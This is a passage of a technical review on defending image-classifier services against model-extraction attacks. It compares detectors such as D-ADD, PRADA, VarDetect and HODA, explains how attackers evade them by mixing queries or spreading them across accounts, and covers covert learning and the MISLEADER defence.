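A false alarm does far more harm when the service returns a wrong label than when it refuses to answer. Atli and colleagues say that deliberately wrong answers may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection. They were discussing DAWN, which occasionally returns wrong answers to watermark stolen copies, but the objection applies to any defence that misleads users.

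Suppose a company sends a suspicious file to a service that labels files as harmful or harmless. The file belongs to a new family of malware, so it looks unlike the training data and the detector flags it. The service then returns the wrong label, which for a harmful file is "harmless", and the company opens it. If the service had refused to answer, the company could have isolated the file or asked an analyst to examine it. The detector is especially likely to flag new malware, which is what customers most need help with.

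For detectors based on confidence, refusing to answer flagged queries can improve the service. The invented classifier from earlier gets 936 of 1,000 images right, including only four of the 40 it flags. If it refuses to answer those 40, it gets 932 of the remaining 960 right, so the accuracy of its answers rises from 93.6% to 97.1%. If it answers them wrongly instead, accuracy falls only slightly, to 93.2%, but the customers who sent them lose the warning that the classifier was unsure.

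The USPS and STL-10 results also suggest that a detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 7% would give some customers wrong answers far more often than others. It might flag most images from a clinic with an older scanner but almost none from a clinic with the same scanner as the training data. The first clinic could not tell the deliberate errors from ordinary ones, so it might conclude that the model is poor and leave. The owner might never find out why, because tests on in-distribution images would still show high accuracy.

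All these detectors measure how unusual a query is, which the defence uses as a sign of bad intent, often wrongly. A tourist who points a bird app at a squirrel sends an OOD query without intending to copy the model. The app has no correct label to give, so a false one doesn't reduce accuracy, but "this doesn't look like a bird" would be more useful. Old museum photographs of birds also look unusual, but a researcher who sends them needs the right species. An attacker who has collected ordinary photographs of the 200 species sends queries that look like any other customer's, and Atli and colleagues consider that limit inherent to every method that looks for OOD queries.

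## Does watching a whole account work better than judging single queries?

One photograph of a kitchen sent to a bird classifier may be a mistake, but an account that sends hundreds of photographs of kitchens, cars and desserts probably isn't identifying birds. Several defences therefore judge an account by its recent queries taken together. Researchers call these detectors stateful because they keep a record of earlier queries.

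### Why weak signals add up

Let $P$ be the distribution of benign queries and $Q$ the distribution of attack queries. The total variation distance, in the standard definition that *Cutoffs for product chains* (2017) uses, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set $A$ of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,\{Q(A)-P(A)\}.$$

If a detector flags the set of inputs $A$, its detection rate is $Q(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, so the difference between the two rates cannot exceed TV. When TV is 0.3, a detector that catches 40% of attack queries must also flag at least 10% of benign ones. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which studies how to distinguish machine-written text from human text, proves a matching limit on AUROC of $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, which is 75.5% when TV is 0.3.

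That limit applies to one text, or one query, at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that an account usually supplies many samples, and that the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. The same mathematics applies to queries. It uses a measure of overlap called the affinity, $\rho=\int\sqrt{p\,q}$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The inequalities in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) give three steps. For a single query, $\rho\le\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$. For $n$ independent queries the affinities multiply, giving $\rho^n$. And one minus the total variation distance is never larger than the affinity. Together,

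$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n\;\le\;\rho^n\;\le\;(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}.$$

The left-hand side is the overlap that remains after $n$ queries, which equals the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the share of attackers missed. With a TV of 0.3, the overlap is 70% for one query, at most 22% for 32 queries and at most 5% for 64. With a weaker signal, such as a TV of 0.1, the formula guarantees an overlap of at most 5% only after about 600 queries.

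Sometimes far fewer queries are enough. Suppose that a tenth of an attacker's queries are of a kind that no customer ever sends, and the rest look exactly like customers' queries. TV is again 0.1, but one query of that kind is enough to identify the attacker, and the chance of seeing none in 29 queries is under 5%. Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that, in the worst case, single-query distances alone can't determine the distance between collections of $n$ queries to better than a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

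If the distance is zero, the formula gives an overlap of 1 for every $n$, so watching the whole account does not help. The distance is zero when the attacker's images come from the same distribution as customers' images.

A long record also amplifies harmless differences. If a clinic's older scanner makes every image slightly unusual, a hundred images make the clinic look more suspicious than one does. The formula assumes that queries are independent, but a customer's photographs often come in similar batches. It describes the best possible detector, which requires knowing the distributions of both customers' and attackers' queries. A real owner knows only roughly what customers send and has to guess what an attacker would send.

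### How D-ADD scores an account

D-ADD, the defence of Mei and colleagues, compares an account's recent queries with the training data, class by class. It reuses the protected model's encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, so it needs no attack examples or extra training.

Before the service opens, the owner runs the training images through the encoder and, as in MisGUIDE, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class $c$, with mean $\mu_c^r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c^r$. For the cat class, the mean gives the features of a typical cat image, and the covariance describes how those features vary between cat images.

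Each account has a sliding window that holds the features of its last $N$ queries. When a new query arrives, D-ADD sorts the window by predicted class, computes a mean $\mu_c^a$ and a covariance $\Sigma_c^a$ for each group, and measures the squared Fréchet distance between the account's distribution and the training distribution:

$$d_c=\|\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2\big(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

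With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training cats. A customer's cats with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9 have a distance of 0.02. An attacker's images that the model labels "cat" might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, for a distance of 0.61. Most of those images would pass individually, since plenty of real cats have a value near 0.5, but as a group their mean is too far from 0 and they vary too little.

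The account's score is the average distance, weighted by the number of queries in each group $X_c$:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_c\frac{|X_c|}{N}\,d_c.$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a randomly chosen label. Otherwise it returns the protected model's answer.

Grouping by class protects customers who need only a few classes. If a farmer submits only photos of horses, they differ greatly from the training set as a whole, but not from its horse images. When Mei and colleagues compared the window with the whole training set instead, the detector did badly on such customers. Weighting every class equally also worked less well than weighting by group size.

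The records are small. A window of 64 queries with 256 features each takes 64 kilobytes, so a gigabyte holds the windows of 16,384 accounts. The calculation adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

### D-ADD's results

The table shows how well the score separates windows of benign queries from windows of attack queries. False alarms are the share of benign windows flagged when the detector catches 95% of attack windows. This relies on the same interpretation of the paper's figures as for MSP and energy.

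| Classifier | Benign queries | Attack queries | Window size $N$ | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST | Clothing | 8 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Clothing | FashionMNIST | Digits | 8 | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Flowers | Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 32 | 0.0% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 256 | 11.1% | 97.9% |
| Digits | USPS, all ten digits | Clothing | 16 | 8.0% | 98.1% |
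| Digits | USPS, three digits only | Clothing | 16 | 14.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 1.1% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 1.8% | 99.7% |

These results are much better than the single-query ones on the same data, where MSP and energy raised false alarms on more than half of the USPS and STL-10 images. But not all of the gain comes from watching the account. Mei and colleagues gave D-ADD a window but applied MSP and energy to one query at a time, and D-ADD also uses the full list of features, while MSP uses a single probability. Averaging MSP over a window would have separated the two effects. In their plots, the scores of benign and attack windows generally move further apart as $N$ grows, so the window itself does matter.

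CIFAR-100 remains the hardest case, with false alarms even with a window of 256 queries. One likely reason is that this window holds only two or three images per class on average, too few to estimate how a class varies.

Mei and colleagues tested hard-label protection with DFMS, the data-free attack designed for hard labels. The window held 256 queries for CIFAR-100 and 64 for the other tasks.

| Task (classes) | Defender accuracy, no defence | Defender accuracy, D-ADD | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, D-ADD |
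|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10) | 99.21% | 99.21% | 97.95% | 10.12% |
| Clothing (10) | 86.08% | 86.08% | 73.78% | 10.34% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.27% | 94.27% | 89.01% | 10.86% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 74.53% | 74.44% | 68.71% | 1.30% |
| Flowers (17) | 88.82% | 88.82% | 67.05% | 5.67% |

Every surrogate is at about the level of random guessing. No defence that judges single queries came close to this level with hard labels, and the random-input defence of Wang, Shen and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 surrogate at 80.5% in the same test. But the result follows almost directly from the detection rates, because the surrogate trains on random labels when an attacker's windows contain only attack queries and the detector flags all of them.

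The defender's accuracy in the table may not hold for every customer. The benign queries are ordinary test images, and the owner sets the threshold by allowing a tiny loss of accuracy on the training images. A customer with USPS digits might well exceed that threshold, and Mei and colleagues don't report the defender's accuracy for such customers. False alarms would also come in runs, because successive windows share all but one query. A customer could get dozens of random labels in a row, whereas a single-query detector would spread the same number of errors over many customers.

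Mei and colleagues call it their fundamental assumption that benign queries as a whole resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, and that the protected model's encoder can capture this difference. An encoder can lose a difference between two sets of images but can't create one, because the total variation distance between their features is at most the distance between the images.

### PRADA, VarDetect and HODA

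*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier stateful detector, compares a client's queries with each other and does not use the training data. For each new query, it finds the distance in pixels to the nearest earlier query with the same predicted label. The distances between a legitimate customer's images tend to follow a bell curve. Jacobian-based attacks move each image by a fixed step, so their distances cluster around a few values. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

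On handwritten digits, PRADA detected the original Jacobian-based attack after 120 queries, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, it missed a variant that took larger steps, because the distances between the variant's queries looked like those of a customer's queries. Juuti and colleagues caught the variant by making the threshold stricter, but this caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly while approaching it.

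PRADA's larger weakness is that it can miss attacks that use ordinary photographs, which lack the artificial spacing it detects. Mei and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish customers sending CIFAR-10 images from an attacker sending CIFAR-100 images, and measured an AUROC of 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, which compares an account's queries with the training data, as D-ADD later did. The owner trains a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into 32 numbers, placing the training images in one region and noisy copies of them in another. VarDetect keeps an account's last 100 queries and compares them with the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points that is near zero when both come from the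 same distribution.

Pal and colleagues blocked each attacker at the first alarm. For an attacker with ImageNet photographs and a budget of 100,000 queries, blocking reduced the accuracy of a traffic-sign surrogate from 94.0% to 6.7%. A Jacobian-based attack on the clothing classifier still reached 75.5%, compared with 84.7% without the defence. That attacker starts from real clothing images, and the answers it received before being blocked were evidently enough to train a fairly accurate copy.

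Choosing a threshold was a problem here too. At 0.25, VarDetect accepted ordinary customers but flagged traffic-sign customers whose signs belonged to classes missing from the training set. At 1.0, it accepted both groups but no longer caught the attacker who sent ImageNet images to the traffic-sign model.

HODA, from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the protected model. The owner saves copies of the model at several points during training and runs every query through all of them. An image is easy if an early copy gives the final label and no later copy changes it, and hard if the label keeps changing until late in training. Customers send many easy images, while attackers send very few. HODA counts an account's queries at each level of difficulty and raises an alarm when those counts correlate too weakly with the normal pattern. It stores only 5 or 11 counts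 per account, but each query needs 5 or 11 predictions.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the three on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the share of attacking accounts detected, with false alarms on at most 0.15% of benign accounts. The HODA results are for the version with 11 saved models.

| Detector | Queries watched | Jacobian-based attack | Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
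| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 0.7% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 73.8% |
| HODA | 50 | 100% | 99.9% |
| HODA | 100 | 100% | 100% |

VarDetect's improvement from 0.7% to 73.8% shows how weak signals can add up. HODA's results are close to perfect, but its inventors reported them, and they depend on customers whose images match the training data. When benign accounts sent STL-10 photographs, 5.3% set off an alarm. A service with 10,000 such customers would wrongly flag about 530, compared with two at the 0.02% rate for ordinary test images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that a looser threshold removed nearly all of these false alarms and barely affected detection, but an owner would need sample images from such customers to know how far to loosen it.

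### Hiding an attack among ordinary queries

An attacker who knows that the service watches accounts can mix in queries that look benign. If a share $m$ of the queries come from the customers' own distribution, the total variation distance falls to $(1-m)\,\mathrm{TV}$. Making 90% of the queries benign, for example, lowers a distance of 0.3 to 0.03. Guaranteeing 5% overlap then takes about 6,650 queries instead of 64. By paying for ten times as many queries, the attacker forces the detector to use a record about a hundred times as long.

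Mei and colleagues analyse this attack differently. They suppose that the attacker has $H$ benign-looking images and that a window passes if at least $x$% of it looks benign. The attacker sends one such image, then $M=\lceil 100/x\rceil-1$ others, and repeats. With a window of $N$ queries, the number that pass is

$$\min(N,\;M+1)\cdot H.$$

With 1,000 benign-looking images and a 10% requirement, $M$ is 9 and the attacker sends 10,000 queries in blocks of ten. When $N=8$, the first eight queries of each block pass because their windows include a benign-looking image. The last two fail, so 8,000 queries pass in total. When $N=64$, the formula gives 10,000, which is slightly too high because some windows of 64 contain only six benign-looking images, which is 9.4% and below the requirement.

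Mei and colleagues conclude that smaller windows are more robust, but the gain in this example is only a fifth, and the formula uses the same 10% requirement for every window size. A larger window estimates the account's distribution more precisely, so an attacker should need a larger share of benign images to avoid detection.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested HODA against an attacker who had 1,000 real images and could send them repeatedly if necessary. Detection improved as HODA examined more queries, which supports keeping longer records. The exception was Knockoff Nets against CIFAR-10 with 90% real images, which HODA could not detect reliably even after 4,000 queries.

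VarDetect, which keeps a record of 100 queries, caught nearly all attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious, but on the clothing task it missed those who kept to 5%. Juuti and colleagues estimate that hiding from PRADA takes 3 to 10 decoy queries for every useful one. Their estimate assumes the attacker can produce suitable decoys, and several simple ways of making them failed.

The test of D-ADD was easier, with real images making up at most 10% of the window. With 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images mixed into the attack, the surrogate reached 89.3% accuracy without a defence and 25.9% against D-ADD. Training on the 5,000 real images alone gave 70.8%, so this attacker would do better to drop the unusual queries.

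### Spreading an attack over many accounts

An attacker can also open many accounts and send a few queries from each, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Juuti and colleagues concede that using enough accounts would defeat PRADA. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues concede that all detectors of this kind share the weakness. They reply that such an attack costs too much. If HODA recognises an attacker after 100 queries, an attack with 50,000 queries needs 500 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number.

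The strength of this reply depends on the service and the attack. Email addresses are easy to get, so much depends on what else a customer must provide to open an account, such as a payment card. A data-free attack with 20 million queries, like the one Truong and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, would need 200,000 accounts at 100 queries each. That is a serious obstacle, but Knockoff Nets needs far fewer accounts.

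Waiting for a long record also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by spreading queries across accounts. If the owner waits for 4,000 queries per account in order to catch attackers who mix in real images, an attacker can split 50,000 queries among 13 accounts without any account reaching 4,000. The same applies to D-ADD if it answers truthfully until a window is full. The attacker would then need about 7,100 accounts against a window of 8 queries, but only about 200 against the window of 256 that CIFAR-100 requires.

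Another reply is to pool accounts. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, built a monitor for decision trees, a simple type of classifier, that estimates how much a group of $k$ users could have learned together. It trains a tree on the group's combined queries and answers and measures how well that tree classifies a set of test examples compared with the owner's tree. Checking every group of five among 1,000 users would require training about 8 trillion trees. The monitor instead starts with the user who has learned most and repeatedly adds whichever user contributes most, which requires about 5,000 trees.

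This catches attackers whose individual queries reveal little, but five honest customers who send many queries may also learn a great deal between them. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the monitor for neural networks on single accounts, and that version gave benign customers high scores for this reason.

FDINet looks for accounts that resemble each other. It measures how far each query's features are from those of typical training images, flags suspicious accounts, and then applies a statistical test to pairs of them. If the test finds no significant difference between two accounts, FDINet treats them as colluding. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy above 91% in a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding.

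That figure is hard to interpret. If it covers all 4,950 pairs of clients, a rule that never reported collusion would be right at least 96% of the time, and if it covers only the colluding pairs, a rule that always reported collusion would score 100%. Each simulated client sent 50,000 queries, enough for a complete Knockoff Nets attack from one account. With 100 queries per account, the test would probably link many unrelated accounts, because it treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign of collusion and would have much less data for detecting one.

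Sadeghzadeh and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having the service alter its answers more strongly the more unusual the account looks. Defences that judge single queries work the same way whoever sends the queries, so they would still cover accounts with too little history to judge, but they would also still cause the false alarms they cause on their own.

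## What happens when attackers use data that resemble the training data?

The owner of a bird classifier can mislead an attacker who sends photographs of kitchens, but not one who sends ordinary photographs of birds. How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can find or generate bird images, and on whether an attacker who has them would still want to copy the model.

### The limit that Atli and colleagues describe

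Knockoff Nets assumes an attacker who doesn't know what the service is for, so sends general photographs. Atli and colleagues think a realistic attacker would know the task and collect matching images from public sources or data vendors. With enough matching images, the attacker's queries "are not going to differ from a benign client".

If an attacker's queries are distributed like benign ones, every detector flags both at the same rate, however long a record of queries it keeps. Atli and colleagues therefore consider this limit inherent in OOD detection. They expect the share of benign queries that their own detector passes to drop to 50%, as if it chose at random.

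Atli and colleagues did not run such an attack, so this argument is untested. The closest evidence is that their detector failed on general objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet.

Queries that resemble the training data can also produce a better surrogate. When Atli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs, the surrogate did worst on horses and deer. It recognised 79% of horses and 84% of deer, while the protected model recognised 96% and 95%. Few of the attacker's photographs had received those two labels. Atli and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker would add images for such classes. Adding real photographs of horses would probably make the surrogate more accurate and the queries less likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

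Atli and colleagues conclude that a service that sells large numbers of cheap queries cannot prevent copying. An owner could charge in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make fake accounts expensive, but would also exclude customers who can't afford it. They recommend more research on watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner identify a copy after the theft.

### Would someone with the right images need to steal?

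Defenders such as Mei and colleagues reply that anyone with plenty of suitable data could train a model without stealing one. *MISLEADER* gives two other reasons why most defences assume that attackers send OOD queries: customers see only the model's answers, and companies keep their training data confidential. Both reasons apply only to the owner's own training set, so attackers could still photograph or download other images of the same kind.

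Another problem with the reply is that labels can be expensive. Suppose an attacker has 50,000 unlabelled bird photographs, an expert charges 50 cents to label each one, and the service charges a tenth of a cent per query. The expert's labels would cost $25,000 and the service's labels $50. This attacker has a strong reason to steal the model despite already having suitable data.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that model stealing often doesn't save an attacker the cost of both the data and the labels, despite common claims that it does, because current attacks implicitly rely on the attacker being able to sample from the protected model's data distribution. This partly supports the defenders, because it implies that an attacker without such data will often get a poor copy. But it also means that attackers who do succeed will often have data that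 an OOD detector has trouble flagging, and that they save only the cost of labels.

The reply is therefore stronger for some services than for others. The table roughly sorts three of the tasks in this report.

| Service | Unlabelled images | Labels | Consequence for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Easy to find | Cheap, since most people can provide them | Little reason to steal |
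| Bird species | Easy to find | Need expertise | Strong reason to steal, with queries that look normal |
| Retina scans | Often private | Need medical expertise | Strong reason to steal, but many attackers would have to send OOD queries |

Returning wrong labels to OOD queries makes the most sense for the case in the last row. Even there, the assumption can fail, because public medical datasets exist. For example, Atli and colleagues got the retina scans for their experiments from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

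The reply doesn't cover reconnaissance at all, because correctly labelled data, however plentiful, contain no information about where the protected model goes wrong.

### Choosing queries from public collections

An attacker without a matching dataset can still pick the more useful images from a general one. *Privacy* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the benefit of choosing with a simple classifier that divides a circle with a straight line through its centre. Learning the line's angle to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random labelled points. An attacker who chooses the points can repeatedly halve the range of possible angles, which takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about nine queries, while the number of random points needed would be roughly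 in the hundreds.

Real image classifiers have no such simple boundary, but attacks use the same idea. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) describes ActiveThief, an earlier attack that uses uncertainty to select the most informative images from public data. These images come from a general collection, so they needn't resemble the training data. Images close to a class boundary also tend to get a low MSP, so Adaptive Misinformation would mislead an attacker on those queries.

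Choosing images to fill gaps in the classes, as Atli and colleagues suggest, has the opposite effect. A classifier trained to recognise horses gives photographs of horses a high MSP. The two ways of selecting images could therefore perform very differently against a defence that returns wrong labels to OOD queries. Neither Atli and colleagues nor Thesia and Suthar tested selected queries against such a defence.

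### Attacks that generate realistic images

Early data-free attacks start with a generator that produces noise, so their first queries are easy to recognise. DFMS, a hard-label attack that Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu published in 2022, avoids this by starting with a generator that already produces natural-looking images. According to *MISLEADER*, DFMS first trains the generator on images of classes unrelated to the task. The attack then trains the generator and the surrogate with the labels that the protected model returns. It used 8 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100.

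DFMS queries share some features with natural photographs but are evidently still distinguishable from the training data. In tests of D-ADD, a defence that misleads OOD queries by returning random labels to flagged accounts, DFMS surrogates did no better than guessing.

The DiMEx attack uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates detailed images from text. It leaves that model unchanged and searches for images on which the protected model's predictions are uncertain. Thesia and Suthar measured agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the protected model give the same label. The table gives their results with hard labels.

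| Task | Queries | Knockoff Nets | Data-free attack of Truong and colleagues | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2,000 | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| | 10,000 | 68.4% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| | 100,000 | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% |
| | 10,000 | 55.2% | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| | 100,000 | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| | 10,000 | 35.0% | 18.0% | 45.0% |
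| | 100,000 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

DiMEx is ahead with small query budgets, but on house numbers and CIFAR-10 the older data-free attack overtakes it by the time the budget reaches 100,000 queries. The older attack's results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries with soft labels on CIFAR-10, whereas Thesia and Suthar report that the same attack reaches 85% agreement with 100,000 hard labels. They don't explain the difference, so the size of DiMEx's advantage is uncertain.

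They say that DiMEx's queries look like benign traffic because Stable Diffusion generates natural-looking images, but they don't measure how close those queries are to the training data. The attack's own goal suggests that many of them are not very close. It looks for images that maximise the entropy of the protected model's answer,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. With ten classes, the maximum is about 2.30. An answer with an MSP of 0.90 has an entropy of at most 0.54, so any answer above 0.55 has an MSP below 0.90. The images that DiMEx values most are therefore ones that Adaptive Misinformation, with that threshold, would answer falsely. An image can look natural to a person and still leave the classifier unsure.

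Thesia and Suthar did not test false labels against attackers whose data resemble the training data. They tested three other defences: PRADA, a filter based on nearest neighbours, and their own detector, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 84.9% without a defence, 61.2% with PRADA and 21.6% with their detector, which lowered accuracy for legitimate users by 1.4%.

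The new detector combines two checks. The first compares the main model's label with those of several smaller models trained on parts of the data, and flags queries on which they disagree. The second tracks each account's queries in the main model's feature space and flags accounts whose queries keep moving in a similar direction, as happens when an attacker refines images step by step. Used alone, the first check reduced the success rate to 55.4% and the second reduced it to 41.2%.

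Each check detects an unusual feature of the queries. Thesia and Suthar attribute the disagreement between models to their decision boundaries diverging on OOD data, which seems to conflict with the claim that DiMEx's queries look benign. If an attacker assembled a collection of bird photographs in advance and sent them in random order, the queries would have neither feature.

*Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a public image generator, but searches for images that the protected model consistently assigns to a chosen class. The attacker starts with one real image per class, receives only hard labels and doesn't know the class names. The attack writes text prompts for the generator and revises them based on how the protected model labels the resulting images. In one example, it learns to remove "pool" from the images for the class "bottle".

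This goal should bring the queries closer to the training data than DiMEx's search for uncertainty does. Zhuang and colleagues report that their measure for judging prompts correlates strongly with the feature distance between generated images and the protected model's data. With a small query budget, their surrogates were up to 22.2% more accurate than those from methods that use class names or human-written prompts. The gain matters most for specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images, for which general photographs make poor queries.

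Stealix is therefore a more serious challenge to OOD detection, although Zhuang and colleagues do not list a test against a defence that misleads OOD queries among their contributions. Such a defence might harm Stealix more than most attacks, because Stealix uses the returned labels to improve its prompts as well as to train the surrogate. False labels early on could steer it towards the wrong images. But if the first generated images pass the detector, the attack gets correct labels throughout.

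### A proof that some queries can be disguised

All these attackers need a source of realistic inputs. A different kind of disguise, studied in cryptography, works even when an attacker's queries have hidden structure that ordinary customers' queries lack.

The result relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). Given an input string $a$, the model counts the positions where $a$ and a secret $n$-bit string $s$ both have a 1. It returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd, but occasionally it returns the wrong bit. Cryptographers assume that recovering $s$ from the model's answers to randomly chosen inputs is impractically slow when $n$ is large. According to Ozer and Yun (April 2026), the fastest known algorithm dates from 2001 and takes about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps.

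The problem becomes easy for someone who can choose the inputs. Suppose the secret is 1011. The input 0110 gives 1, because it shares a single 1 with the secret. Changing the input's first bit gives 1110, which shares two 1s and returns 0. The answer changed, so the first bit of the secret must be 1. Repeating this with a few different inputs for each position overcomes the noise, and recovering the whole secret takes about $n$ queries, up to a logarithmic factor.

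A model owner would easily notice pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) hides them by adding a mask to each query. The mask looks random, but the attacker builds it from a secret and can use that secret to interpret the answers. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the masked queries from random strings could also solve a problem that is hard under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption.

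Their formal guarantee uses a simulator, an efficient program that is given only random inputs and their labels. It must produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell apart from the attacker's real record. If honest customers send random strings, an efficient monitor that lets them through must therefore let the attacker through at almost the same rate, or it could be used to break the assumption. The total variation distance between the customers' queries and the attacker's may still be large, but a detector would need an impractical amount of computation to exploit it.

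Canetti and Karchmer prove this for noisy parity functions and for polynomial-size decision trees. For decision trees, they assume that LPN is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. They also point out that such attacks get around defences that monitor queries. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) cites later work by Karchmer for the conclusion that these attacks can evade any polynomial-time detector. Karchmer proves that, under the same assumption about LPN, no efficient monitor for models computable by small decision trees can both leave honest clients alone and stop every attacker.

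The decision-tree result doesn't prove that OOD detection fails for image classifiers. It applies to strings of independent random bits, and customers of a bird classifier don't send random pixels. The queries in a covert attack that did so would look like static, and most detectors should flag them. The proof also covers decision trees, not the large neural networks that owners usually want to protect.

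Ozer and Yun describe a method that recovers neural networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units from roughly $h\log h$ queries, if the units are sufficiently different from each other. The method doesn't extend to deeper networks. A deeper network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to any efficient attacker, and no efficient method can copy such a network from its answers. But a useful image classifier isn't built to behave randomly, so this result gives little reason to think it would be hard to copy.

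Canetti and Karchmer note that disguising queries is only interesting when learning from random examples is hard. When it is easy, as *Covert Quantum Learning* observes, the learner can send random queries, which an observer could trivially simulate. An image classifier learned its task from examples, so an attacker with thousands of bird photographs can learn it the same way and needs no cryptography to hide.

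The work also considers an owner, or anyone between the owner and the attacker, who alters the answers. The attacker, who holds some random examples with known labels, then either learns a good model or notices the tampering and stops. The owner could still prevent the copy by giving false answers, but honest customers whose queries look the same would receive them too.

### MISLEADER's attempt to do without detection

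*MISLEADER*, by Cheng, Zhu, Zheng and Dong, gives every query the same treatment. The owner replaces the original model with one that should be accurate for customers but hard for a surrogate to imitate. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_d\;\big[U(f,d;P)-\lambda\,U(S,f;Q)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S=\arg\min_{S'}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(S'(x),d(x))\big].$$

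Here $f$ is the original model, $d$ is the model the owner deploys, and $S$ is the surrogate. $P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $Q$ is the distribution of the attacker's queries. $U$ measures agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the owner puts on resisting theft. The attacker solves the inner problem by training $S$ to match $d$, and the owner solves the outer problem, anticipating the attacker's response.

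The owner doesn't know $Q$, so the method simulates it by altering training images. It crops, flips, rotates or distorts them, changes their colours and turns some of them grey. With $\tilde P$ for the distribution of these altered images, the training objective becomes

$$\min_d\max_S\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),d(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\big[\mathcal{L}(S(x),d(x))\big].$$

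Training alternates between a simulated surrogate and the deployed model. The surrogate takes several steps towards matching the deployed model's answers on altered images. The deployed model then takes a step that keeps it accurate on real images while moving its answers on altered images away from the surrogate's. To stay accurate, it learns from both the true labels and the original model's probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0.001 and 0.1.

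The owner wanted the surrogate to disagree with the original model $f$, but the training procedure has a slightly different objective, which is to make the surrogate disagree with the deployed model $d$. A surrogate could fail to reproduce the details of $d$ and still classify most birds correctly.

The owner trains three networks of different designs in this way and averages their probabilities for every query. In tests with a single deployed network, a surrogate was most accurate when it shared that network's design, so mixing designs should leave an attacker without an exact match. This defence has to run all three networks for each query, whereas the diverse ensemble of Kariyappa and colleagues runs only one of its five.

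The table shows surrogate accuracy. In the data-free attacks, the surrogates use LeNet5 for digits and a version of ResNet-18 for photographs. "Best rival" is the most effective of the other defences in the same comparison.

| Attack | Task | No defence | Best rival | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free, soft labels | Digits | 98.8% | 56.0% | 11.8% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 46.6% | 40.7% |
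| | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
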